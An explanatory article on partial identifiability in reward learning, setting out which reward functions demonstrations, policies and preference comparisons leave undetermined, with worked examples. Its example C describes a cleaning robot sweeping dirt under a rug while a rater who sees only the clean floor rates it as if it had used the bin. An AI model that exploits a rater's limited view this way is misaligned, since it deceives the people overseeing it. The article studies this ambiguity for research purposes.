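# Partial identifiability in reward learning: which rewards the data cannot distinguish

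## What does it mean for data to leave a reward undetermined?

In reward learning, an algorithm infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what someone wants, from that person's behaviour or judgements. Engineers use it when a task is too complex for them to write a good reward function by hand. Often, even unlimited data can only narrow the reward function down to a set of many functions that fit the data equally well. The reward function is then called partially identifiable, or ambiguous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes this set for several common kinds of data and identifies when the ambiguity does harm.

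### States, rewards and policies

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions in sequence. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step an agent in state s takes an action a and arrives in a next state s'. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function R(s, a, s') gives a number to each such step. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return G is the total reward along it, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

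G = R(s0, a0, s1) + γR(s1, a1, s2) + γ²R(s2, a2, s3) + …

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy order ranks all policies by expected return, and the policies at the top are optimal. The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from s onwards, so Q(s, a) is the average of R(s, a, s') + γV(s') over the possible next states s'. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), compares taking action a first with following the policy from the start. Under an optimal policy, no action has a positive advantage, and the optimal actions are those with an advantage of zero.

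Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent can go from s0 to s2, where the process ends, either directly or through s1 (example A). The direct route gives a reward of 1. The detour gives 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The direct route is optimal, and the detour has an advantage of −0.1 only because its reward comes one step later.

### Inferring a reward from a person

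Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an observed policy. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. The simplest assumption is that the person acts optimally. Since people make mistakes, many algorithms instead assume a Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the advantage under an optimal policy and β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. In example A, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the direct route about 52% of the time with β = 1 and about 73% with β = 10. A third common model is the maximal causal entropy (MCE) policy, which maximises return plus a bonus for randomness.

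Other algorithms learn from comparisons. Someone looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. The usual model again allows for mistakes, and makes them more likely when the two returns are close: the probability of preferring trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 is

exp(βG2) / (exp(βG1) + exp(βG2)).

Applied to the two routes of example A, this formula happens to give the same 52% and 73%.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the learnt reward is for. When the goal is to imitate an expert, a wrong reward is good enough if it produces the right behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm for learning a task such as driving from an expert. They proved that its policy performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Hadfield-Menell,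 Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an autonomous system has to align its values with those of the people around it to help them without unwarranted risk. For that purpose, a false account of what a person wants is a failure even if it predicts the person's past behaviour perfectly.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) draw the same distinction and focus mainly on understanding preferences. This goal also leads them to study misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and the process that produced the data. No simple model captures how people's wants lead to their actions, so anyone inferring true preferences from behaviour needs to know how much error a wrong model causes.

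### Data sources and uses

Skalse and colleagues treat every kind of data as a function f of the reward function. A reward function R would produce the data f(R), such as a policy, or the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another for every pair of trajectories. The learner observes f(R*), where R* is the true reward function. With unlimited samples it knows f(R*) exactly, and a reasonable learner ends with some reward function R' that fits, meaning that f(R') = f(R*). If several reward functions fit, R' may not be R*, because the data don't favour the true one and the learner's built-in biases determine which one it picks.

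The function f sorts all reward functions into classes, with R1 and R2 in the same class exactly when f(R1) = f(R2). We can learn from the data which class contains R*, but not which member of that class it is. Every class would have one member if f returned the reward function itself, while all reward functions would be in a single class if f returned the same data whatever the person wanted.

When Ng and Russell formalized inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they identified "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. This set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. They used a rule of thumb to pick one member, choosing the reward function that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. Skalse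 and colleagues describe the whole set instead of choosing one member, arguing that this gives practitioners results suited to the data they have.

Whether a large class is a problem depends on what the reward is for. Let g be a second function of the reward function, whose output is whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. Learning R' instead of R* does no harm to this use if g(R') = g(R*). The use is therefore safe with data from f if

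f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2), for all reward functions R1 and R2.

Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and say that f is no more ambiguous than g. It holds when every class of f lies inside a single class of g. The classes of g therefore show its ambiguity tolerance, meaning the differences between reward functions that do not affect the use. The relation also compares two kinds of data. If f ≤ g but not g ≤ f, then f carries strictly more information about the reward.

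This condition is demanding because a single pair of reward functions can violate it, however odd the pair and however unlikely anyone is to have those preferences. It is also all-or-nothing, so a small error counts as much as a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, partly address this by measuring a class by its diameter, the largest distance between two of its members.

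Ambiguity also carries over to later steps of a computation. Suppose that g(R) can be computed from f(R) alone, so that g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h. If f(R1) = f(R2), then g(R1) = h(f(R1)) = h(f(R2)) = g(R2). Further computation can therefore merge classes but not split them. A Boltzmann-rational policy, for example, depends on the reward only through the optimal Q-function, so two reward functions with the same optimal Q-function have the same Boltzmann-rational policy. If the Q-function leaves the reward too ambiguous for some purpose, so does the policy, whatever algorithm is used to infer the reward.

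### Potential shaping

A class of reward functions is usually infinite, so the practical way to describe it is by the transformations that turn one member into another. The data determine R up to a set of transformations T if the reward functions that produce the same data as R are exactly those we can get by applying a transformation in T to R.

The best-known transformation is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state (and zero to states where the process ends), and replace R with

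R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In example A, let Φ(s1) = −2 and let Φ be zero at s0 and s2. The direct route still has a reward of 1. The detour's first step now has a reward of 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8, and its second has a reward of 1 + 0 − (−2) = 3. Both rewards have changed, but the detour's return is still −1.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.9.

The reason is a telescoping sum. Over a trajectory of n steps, shaping adds

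[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sn) − Φ(sn−1)].

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice at the same power of γ, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except γⁿΦ(sn) − Φ(s0). The first of these terms goes to zero as the trajectory grows longer, so the return of a whole trajectory changes only by −Φ(s0), which is the same for every trajectory from the same start. Shaping also lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantage doesn't change, and the Boltzmann-rational person of example A still takes the direct route 52% of the time.

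The original and shaped reward functions describe the person differently. Under the original function, entering s1 is neither good nor bad. Under the shaped one, entering s1 has a reward of −1.8 and leaving it has a reward of 3. A learner that has only watched the person choose between the routes cannot know which description is true. This doesn't matter if the learner only has to choose a route for the person, but it can't use the data to find out whether the person minds being in s1.

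Some kinds of data restrict the value of Φ at the starting state. If Φ(s0) were 5, the return of both routes would fall by 5, and someone who could see the returns would notice. Skalse and colleagues call shaping k-initial if Φ equals k at every possible starting state. If the process has no end states, adding a constant c to every reward is also shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

Potential shaping comes from work on speeding up training. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, but these can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), retell the case of a simulated bicycle whose designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for driving towards the goal but forgot to punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point. If the extra reward is a difference of potentials, the agent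 loses when moving away whatever it gained when approaching, so circling earns no extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form always preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, apart from multiplication by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them without further assumptions about the environment.

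This freedom is useful to a reward designer, but it makes the reward ambiguous to a learner trying to infer it from data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) recounts that the economists Magnac and Thesmar found the same freedom in 2002 in econometric models of choice over time, which are equivalent to IRL with an MCE policy.

### Changes that depend on the environment

When the transition dynamics are fixed, more changes to the reward have no effect on the data. Consider a gamble that leads to either of two states with equal probability (example B). One reward function pays 1 in both cases. Another pays 11 if the agent lands in the first state and −9 if it lands in the second. Both have a mean of 1, so they give the same Q-function, which depends on the reward of a step only through its mean. Skalse and colleagues use the term S'-redistribution for any change of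 rewards across possible next states that keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same. S'-redistribution also allows any change to the reward of a step that has probability zero.

One could avoid S'-redistribution by defining rewards on states and actions only, replacing the two separate payments with their mean of 1. But Skalse and Abate point out that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under one particular set of dynamics. If the odds were 90 to 10, the second gamble would be worth 9 instead of 1, so it matters which reward function is the true one when the learnt reward has to be used in a changed environment.

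Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, which changes the units but not the order of policies. Zero-preserving monotonic transformations are more general. They keep the rewards of single steps in the same order and keep zero at zero, but they may stretch the gaps between rewards unevenly, as cubing every reward does.

An optimality-preserving transformation is any change of reward that leaves the same actions optimal in every state. Formally, R2 is such a transformation of R1 if there is some function Ψ of the state for which the average of R2(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') over next states is at most Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R1. Ψ acts as the new optimal value function and can be chosen freely. In example A, suppose the reward for the first step of the detour changes from 0 to −50. Setting Ψ to 1 at s0 and s1 and 0 at s2 satisfies the condition,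 since the direct route gives exactly 1 and the detour gives −50 + 0.9 = −49.1. The detour was slightly worse than the direct route and is now much worse. Shaping cannot produce this change, because it preserves advantages.

Masking lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set of steps and holds it fixed on all others. The set may consist of impossible steps, which have probability zero, or more broadly of unreachable steps, which no trajectory from a starting state includes.

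These transformations overlap. A mask of impossible steps is a case of S'-redistribution, and shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling are all optimality-preserving. Monotonic transformations are not always optimality-preserving, and neither are masks of steps that the agent can take. For example, a mask that changes the reward for the direct route in example A from 1 to −1 makes the detour the better choice.

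## Which rewards does each kind of data fail to tell apart?

Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards each common data source cannot distinguish in a single, fixed environment. They assume the learner knows the transition dynamics, the discount factor and the behavioural model, including β. The table lists what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. A full trajectory begins in a starting state, while a fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory that may begin anywhere. A lottery is a probability distribution over full trajectories.

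| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-function | S'-redistribution |
| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | All optimality-preserving transformations |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping; S'-redistribution |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at starting states; unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with Φ constant across starting states; unreachable steps |
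| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible steps |
| Preferences between lotteries | Shaping with Φ constant across starting states; unreachable steps; positive scaling |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Impossible steps; positive scaling; in some environments, other zero-preserving monotonic transformations |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least shaping with Φ constant across starting states, unreachable steps and positive scaling; the exact set is unknown |

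### Q-functions and policies

Nobody hands a learner a Q-function, but every policy in the table inherits its ambiguity. Rearranging the equation that defines Q(s, a) gives

mean of R(s, a, s') = Q(s, a) − γ × mean of V(s').

A learner who knows Q and the policy can compute V, and therefore the mean reward for each state-action pair. These means determine Q, so Q contains no further information about the reward. Q thus determines the reward exactly up to S'-redistribution.

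An optimal policy is much less informative. Someone who watches a perfect traveller in example A learns that the direct route is better, but not by how much. The theorem requires the policy to take every optimal action with nonzero probability, because otherwise an action the person never takes might be as good as the ones they do. Skalse and colleagues also assume that the policy depends only on the set of optimal actions in each state. This rules out contrived cases, such as a person who encodes their whole reward function in the digits of the probability that they choose one of two equally good actions over the other.

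For a Boltzmann-rational policy, the derivation starts from the ratio between the probabilities of two actions a and b in the same state. Each probability is proportional to exp(βA), so the normalising constant cancels, and so does V(s):

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β[A(s, a) − A(s, b)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

In example A with β = 1, the two probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.1, the difference between the two returns.

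These ratios compare actions within one state and never across states. Suppose that R1 and R2 produce the same policy. Their Q-values then have the same differences within each state, so there is some function Φ of the state alone for which Q2(s, a) = Q1(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of the best action shifts by the same amount, so V2(s) = V1(s) − Φ(s). Putting both into the equation for the mean reward gives

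mean of R2(s, a, s') = Q1(s, a) − Φ(s) − γ × mean of [V1(s') − Φ(s')]
= mean of [R1(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)].

R2 therefore has the same mean rewards as R1 shaped with Φ, so any remaining difference between them is S'-redistribution. The converse also holds, since neither shaping nor S'-redistribution changes the advantages.

The MCE policy uses a "soft" Q-function, in which the value of a state is (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)) instead of the largest Q-value. Lowering every Q-value in a state by Φ(s) also lowers this value by Φ(s), so the rest of the argument still holds. The two models usually predict different behaviour for the same reward, but they leave the same rewards indistinguishable.

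Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states, m actions, no end states and rewards that depend only on state and action, the reward function has nm values. The policy has m − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(m − 1) in all, which leaves n numbers undetermined, and these are the values of Φ in the n states.

In practice, learners usually see trajectories rather than the policy itself. A Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy sometimes takes each available action and eventually visits every reachable state, so the learner loses information only about the rewards of unreachable steps. An optimal policy may never visit some reachable states, and the rewards there can vary greatly, though not arbitrarily. The perfect traveller of example A never enters s1. Leaving s1 could have a reward of 1,000, as long as entering it has a reward below −899. Otherwise the detour would be at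 least as good as the direct route.

### The same result in economics

Economists study decisions about education, jobs, retirement and having children using models of choice over time, in which people's choices vary because of temporary shocks to their preferences that the researcher cannot observe. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that such choices do not determine people's utilities until the researcher fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference alternative. Then exactly one set of utilities for the other alternatives fits the data.

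Specifying the reward of one "anchor" action in each state removes the freedom to choose Φ. Kang explains that, for the MCE policy, the observed probability of the anchor action then gives an equation relating the state's value to the values of the states that follow. The equations for all states have a single solution, which rules out a state-dependent shift. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, and the researcher put its cost into the model instead of estimating it from behaviour.

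Skalse and colleagues take the counterparts of the shock distribution and the discount factor γ as known. Magnac and Thesmar, following the econometrician Charles Manski, note that for any model of people who care about the future, some model of people who ignore it fits the data at least as well. If γ is unknown, the reward is therefore more ambiguous than the table shows.

These results concern finite sets of states. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended the MCE result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the positions of a robot arm, for tasks of fixed length. Two reward functions of state and action give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, with a potential that may change at each time step, and by changes that matter only with probability zero.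 For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they also found that the changes of weights that leave behaviour the same do not depend on the true weights. An engineer who knows the dynamics could therefore work out, before collecting any demonstrations, which combinations of weights the demonstrations will not determine.

### Returns and noisy comparisons

Suppose that someone gives the learner the exact return of every full trajectory. Shaping changes these returns by −Φ(s0), so Φ has to be zero at the starting states. It may take any value elsewhere, and the reason that nothing besides shaping stays hidden is as follows. Let R and R' agree on all full returns, and take a state s that a path from a starting state reaches after n steps. The return of a trajectory along this path is G(path) + γⁿG(rest). Since R and R' agree on the total, they must differ on the rest by

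G(rest) − G'(rest) = [G'(path) − G(path)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not depend on what happens after s, so the difference is the same for every continuation from s. This difference is the potential Φ(s).

Noisy comparisons of full trajectories are nearly as informative as exact returns. With Boltzmann noise, the log-odds of preferring trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 are β(G2 − G1). The learner can compare every trajectory with one reference trajectory to obtain all returns up to a common constant, so Φ can now take any value k at the starting states, provided it is the same for all of them.

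Returns and comparisons also distinguish some reward functions that no policy can. In example B, one reward function gives 1 whichever way the gamble turns out, and the other gives 11 or −9. Both lead to the same choice of whether to gamble. But if the person compares the two outcomes afterwards, the first reward function makes them indifferent, while the second makes them prefer the outcome with reward 11 almost every time.

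If the person can compare fragments, only the rewards of impossible steps remain open. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. If p is the probability of preferring the step, then

R(s, a, s') = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

This settles whether the person minds being in s1, which example A left open. With β = 1, someone whose reward for entering s1 is 0 would prefer the step to nothing half the time, while someone whose reward is −1.8 would do so about 14% of the time. But the person has to judge the step without regard to where it leads, and it is not obvious that people can do this.

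Noiseless preferences between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of returns. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 3 and 4. A person who maximises expected return is indifferent between getting 3 for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 0. Multiplying all returns by ten would not change this indifference, which is why positive scaling appears in that row of the table.

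### Why noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones

Under the Boltzmann model, a person who makes mistakes is easier to learn from than one who makes none, because mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Their frequency therefore measures how much better one option is than another. A perfect chooser takes the better option every time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100. Mistakes do not help in this way if their rate is the same whatever the stakes. If a person always acts optimally 90% of the time and at random otherwise, their behaviour is exactly as ambiguous as an optimal policy.

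All of this extra information depends on knowing the form of the noise. Suppose people prefer option A to B 73% of the time and A to C 99% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, the gap in return between A and C is about 4.6 times the gap between A and B. If the noise is instead normally distributed, another common assumption, the ratio is about 3.8, and we can't tell from these percentages alone which ratio is right.

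β may be unknown even when the form is known. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged, so an unknown β adds positive scaling to the Boltzmann and MCE rows of the table. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, handles this for a reward that is a weighted sum of components by making the weights add up to 1 and estimating the noise separately. Fixing the noise level in advance would have worked poorly because reward gaps in that model are never larger than 1, so with β = 1 no preference could be stronger than 73% to 27%.

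β may also vary from one comparison to the next, for example because people look at some pairs more carefully than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward gap multiplied by the rater's attention to that pair, plus a default leaning towards one of the options. Whatever rewards and attention levels one proposes, some set of default leanings reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. If there are no default leanings, the rewards only have to agree with the direction of each preference, since a suitable level of attention can account for its strength. The comparisons then carry no more information than noiseless ones. The sizes of the gaps can be recovered in the Boltzmann case only because the model uses one β for everything.

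The theorems also assume that the learner knows each probability exactly, which would take infinitely many repetitions of every comparison. Telling a 52.5% preference from indifference with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 repetitions. Large reward gaps are even harder to tell apart. With β = 1, a gap of 10 leads to one mistake in about 22,000 choices and a gap of 12 to one in about 163,000, so in any realistic data set the choices look perfect in both cases.

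### Comparisons without noise

A noiseless comparison shows only which of two returns is larger. How much ambiguity remains depends on the environment. If every episode consists of one rewarded step, rewards of 1 and 2 produce the same order as rewards of 1 and 100. The difference matters when outcomes are random, because a 10% chance of 2 is worse than a certain 1, but a 10% chance of 100 is better.

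Longer fragments can reduce this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice yields 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their common scale unknown. For fragments in general, they prove that the ambiguity always includes positive scaling and, apart from changes to the rewards of impossible steps, never goes beyond zero-preserving monotonic transformations.

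For full trajectories, the 2023 paper proves that the changes listed in the table are always undetectable, and that in some environments other changes are too. It does not describe the complete set of undetectable changes, so it gives only a lower bound on the ambiguity.

If a person ranks every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the dynamics make impossible, and γ is at least 0.5, the ranking determines a reward function of state and action up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when two such reward functions produce the same ranking, their returns satisfy G1 = bG2 + c for some positive b and some c. Comparing a sequence with the same sequence minus its first step then gives R1(s, a) = bR2(s, a) + (1 − γ)c.

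This works because discounting makes it possible to measure one reward in terms of another. Suppose one action has a reward of 0, another has a reward of 1, and a third has an unknown reward r between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The person ranks "the third action once, then nothing" against sequences that mix the first two actions. A reward of 1 at step t contributes γᵗ, and when γ is at least 0.5, sums of different powers of γ can take every value between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Some mixture is therefore worth exactly r and ties with the third action. When γ = 0.5, finding that mixture is the same as writing r in binary. Skalse and Abate do not know whether their theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but most applications use a γ of 0.9 or more.

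The need to rank impossible sequences is a more serious restriction. If the environment is shaped like a tree, so that no state ever recurs, and the person ranks only possible sequences, the returns can be changed in any way that keeps their order without changing the rankings. Skalse and Abate consider the full set of sequences more relevant, since a reward function built for one tree would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere. That is a good argument for designing rewards, but it is less useful for collecting data, because human raters would have to judge sequences that could never happen.

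### Answers to the same prompt

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with the scores of the two answers in place of returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The amount can differ between prompts.

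When raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the data leave a separate constant in the reward for each prompt undetermined. This is more ambiguity than the table gives for noisy comparisons of full trajectories. If we treat the prompt as the starting state, the constant is a potential at that state. The theorem allows only one constant for all starting states because it assumes that raters also compare trajectories with different starting states.

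Statisticians describe the same problem with a graph that has a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that fixing one constant determines all the scores if the graph is connected. With comparisons only within prompts, the graph has at least as many separate pieces as there are prompts, and each piece has its own constant to fix.

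The data don't determine how a reward model's scores for answers to different prompts compare. A high score for a poem and a low score for a piece of code don't show that the user is happier with the poem, because the data would fit equally well if the code scored higher. Such comparisons depend on how the neural network generalises, though they may look sensible because it has learnt from many prompts at once. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn the strength of preferences, similarly concludes that scores are comparable only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons.

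### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far the person has always known the whole trajectory. If a rater sees only part of it and judges by the average return of all trajectories that would have looked the same, the choices depend on the reward only through these averages. The choices therefore can't reveal any change to the reward that preserves the averages. This adds to any ambiguity the comparisons would have left anyway.

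For example, a cleaning robot can put dirt in the bin or sweep it under a rug, and the rater sees a clean floor in both cases (example C). The rater believes that 90% of clean floors come from using the bin. If the rater's reward is 1 for the bin and −1 for the rug, a clean floor is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average. If the reward is 0 for the bin and 8 for the rug, the average is also 0.8. The ratings are therefore identical, although a rater with the first reward wants the robot to use the bin and a rater with the second wants it to use the rug.

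The arithmetic resembles S'-redistribution, but in example B the state that follows the gamble is random. Here the robot chooses where the dirt goes, so different actions are optimal under the two reward functions. The learner must also know what the rater believes. If the rater thought that half of clean floors came from sweeping dirt under the rug, the averages would be 0 and 4, and the same two reward functions would produce different ratings.

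## When does the remaining ambiguity matter, and what reduces it?

Whether the ambiguity does harm depends mainly on where the learnt reward is used. Most data sources determine everything needed to choose a policy in the environment that produced the data, but they may determine very little of what is needed in a new one.

### Staying in the same environment

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that, if the agent can reach every state, two reward functions order policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. The order stays the same because shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, S'-redistribution doesn't change it, and positive scaling multiplies every return by the same positive number.

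To see why nothing else preserves the order, count how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight by the discount factor. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies times the mean rewards. Any mixture of two policies' frequencies is also the frequencies of some policy, so the policy order ranks mixtures too, much as preferences between lotteries do. Two sums that rank all mixtures alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The frequencies of every policy also satisfy one equation for each state s:

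visits to s = probability of starting in s + γ × arrivals in s.

Apart from S'-redistribution, a reward change can add the same constant to every policy's return only through these equations. Multiplying each equation by −Φ(s) and summing gives exactly the effect of shaping.

Q-functions, Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies, exact returns, noisy comparisons and preferences between lotteries therefore all determine the policy order, but an optimal policy determines only which policies are optimal. If example A had a third route with a return of 0.5, changing the reward for the first step of the detour from 0 to −50 would keep the direct route optimal but move the detour from second place to third. This doesn't matter if training finds the best route. In practice, training often fails to find it, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole order may be prudent.

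Skalse concludes that the ambiguity is not very problematic for practical purposes, since most data sources determine the policy order. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that for MCE policies with a known noise level, behaviour also determines how much better one policy is than another. The learner can use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. In example A with β = 1, this gives −0.64 for the direct route, −0.74 for the first step of the detour and 0 for the second step, where the person has no choice. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 1, and both sets of rewards put the direct route ahead by 0.1. The substitute rewards also correctly predict what the person would do if they lost one of their options, as long as the other actions work as before.

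Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they may not reveal the sizes of the rewards. A certain reward of 1 is worse than an even chance of 0 or 3, but better than an even chance of 0 or 1.5. The outcomes have the same order in both cases, so a learner that knows only the order cannot tell whether to gamble. If nothing depended on chance, the ranking would be enough, because the best policy would be the one that leads to the top-ranked trajectory. Otherwise, the learner has to ask about the gamble itself or find other comparisons that reveal the sizes.

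### Moving to a new environment

People often want to use a learnt reward in a different setting from the one where it was learnt. Engineers train robots in simulators whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's. Economists want to predict how people will respond to a change in policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study estimated people's preferences under this tax and used them to predict the effects of lower taxes, which the country had little experience of.

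If the agent could not reach most of the new environment's states before, the data can't guarantee anything about what to do there. But Skalse and colleagues prove that much smaller changes can have a similar effect. For each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, we can pick any mean reward. Some reward function will have all of these mean rewards under the new dynamics, yet differ from the true one only by S'-redistribution under the old dynamics.

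The proof needs only two equations for each state and action. In example B, let x and y be the rewards for landing in the first and second states. At even odds, the mean has to be 1. Now let the odds change to 60 to 40 in favour of the first state, and suppose that we want the new mean to be L:

0.5x + 0.5y = 1
0.6x + 0.4y = L

The solution is x = 5L − 4 and y = 6 − 5L for any L. In general, a solution exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

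Setting L to 1 gives the reward function with a reward of 1 in both states, and setting it to 3 gives the one with rewards of 11 and −9. Suppose the agent can also take a safe option worth 2. At even odds, the gamble is worth 1 under both reward functions, so the safe option is better. At 60 to 40, the gamble is still worth 1 under the first reward function but is worth 3 under the second, so the best choice depends on which one is correct, and watching the person at even odds can never show that.

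The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, and smaller changes in the dynamics require more extreme rewards. At odds of 51 to 49, rewards of 11 and −9 have a mean of only 1.2, and a mean of 3 would require rewards of 101 and −99. A learner that can rule out such extreme rewards therefore has some protection against small changes in the dynamics.

The result applies to all data that can be computed from a Q-function, including all three kinds of policy. Comparisons of trajectories are more informative because they show which outcome of the gamble the person prefers. They leave some shaping undetermined, but shaping preserves the policy order under any dynamics as long as γ stays the same. So noisy comparisons of full trajectories also determine the policy order in the new environment, provided every step the agent can reach there was also reachable in the old one.

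### Rewards that ignore the next state

All of this assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. Many researchers define rewards on states and actions only, which rules out S'-redistribution. This restriction usually doesn't limit someone designing a task, because they can add states that record what happened. But Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward learner may have no data about those extra states. Leaving out the next state then means assuming, for example, that a person's reward for gambling doesn't depend on the outcome.

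Even under this assumption, shaping can cause errors in a new environment. Suppose γ is 0.9, and gambling has a reward of 1 and leads to one of two states, each followed by one more step with a reward of 0. Let Φ be 10 in the first of these states and 0 elsewhere. At even odds, shaping raises the reward for gambling by 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, to 5.5, and lowers the reward for leaving the first state to −10. The gamble is still worth 5.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. If the new environment changes the odds to 60 to 40 in favor of the first state, the gamble is worth 5.5 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.1 under the shaped reward function, but still 1 under the original. A safe option worth 0.5 would then be better than the gamble under the shaped reward function and worse under the original.

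If the reward could depend on the next state, shaping would add 9 only when the agent landed in the first state, and the changes would cancel at any odds. Replacing this 9 with 4.5, its average under the old odds, makes the changes cancel only at those odds. Assuming that the reward does not depend on the next state still reduces the ambiguity, since only one number per state remains free.

### Combining data sources

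Collecting more than one kind of data can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone if each distinguishes some reward functions that the other does not. Q-values and exact returns meet this condition, because Q-values rule out shaping and returns rule out S'-redistribution. If the agent can reach every state, the two together determine the reward of every possible step.

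However, learners don't observe Q-values, and most data sources seem to have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. For example, if a learner has unlimited noisy comparisons of full trajectories, demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person add no information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments would help more.

### Watching the same person in several environments

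Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to an added constant. They assume an MCE policy, known dynamics and rewards that depend only on state and action. Given the policy π, they show that any function V of the state is the value function of exactly one reward function that produces π:

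R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × mean of V(s').

V can't be inferred at all from the policy in one environment. But a second environment gives a second formula for the same R, with its own policy, dynamics and V. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. With n states and m actions, there are nm equations for 2n unknowns (the n values of V in each environment), so two actions can be enough.

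The equations don't always have a unique solution. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the two environments fail to identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward function. A constant can always be added to every reward, so the constant remains unknown.

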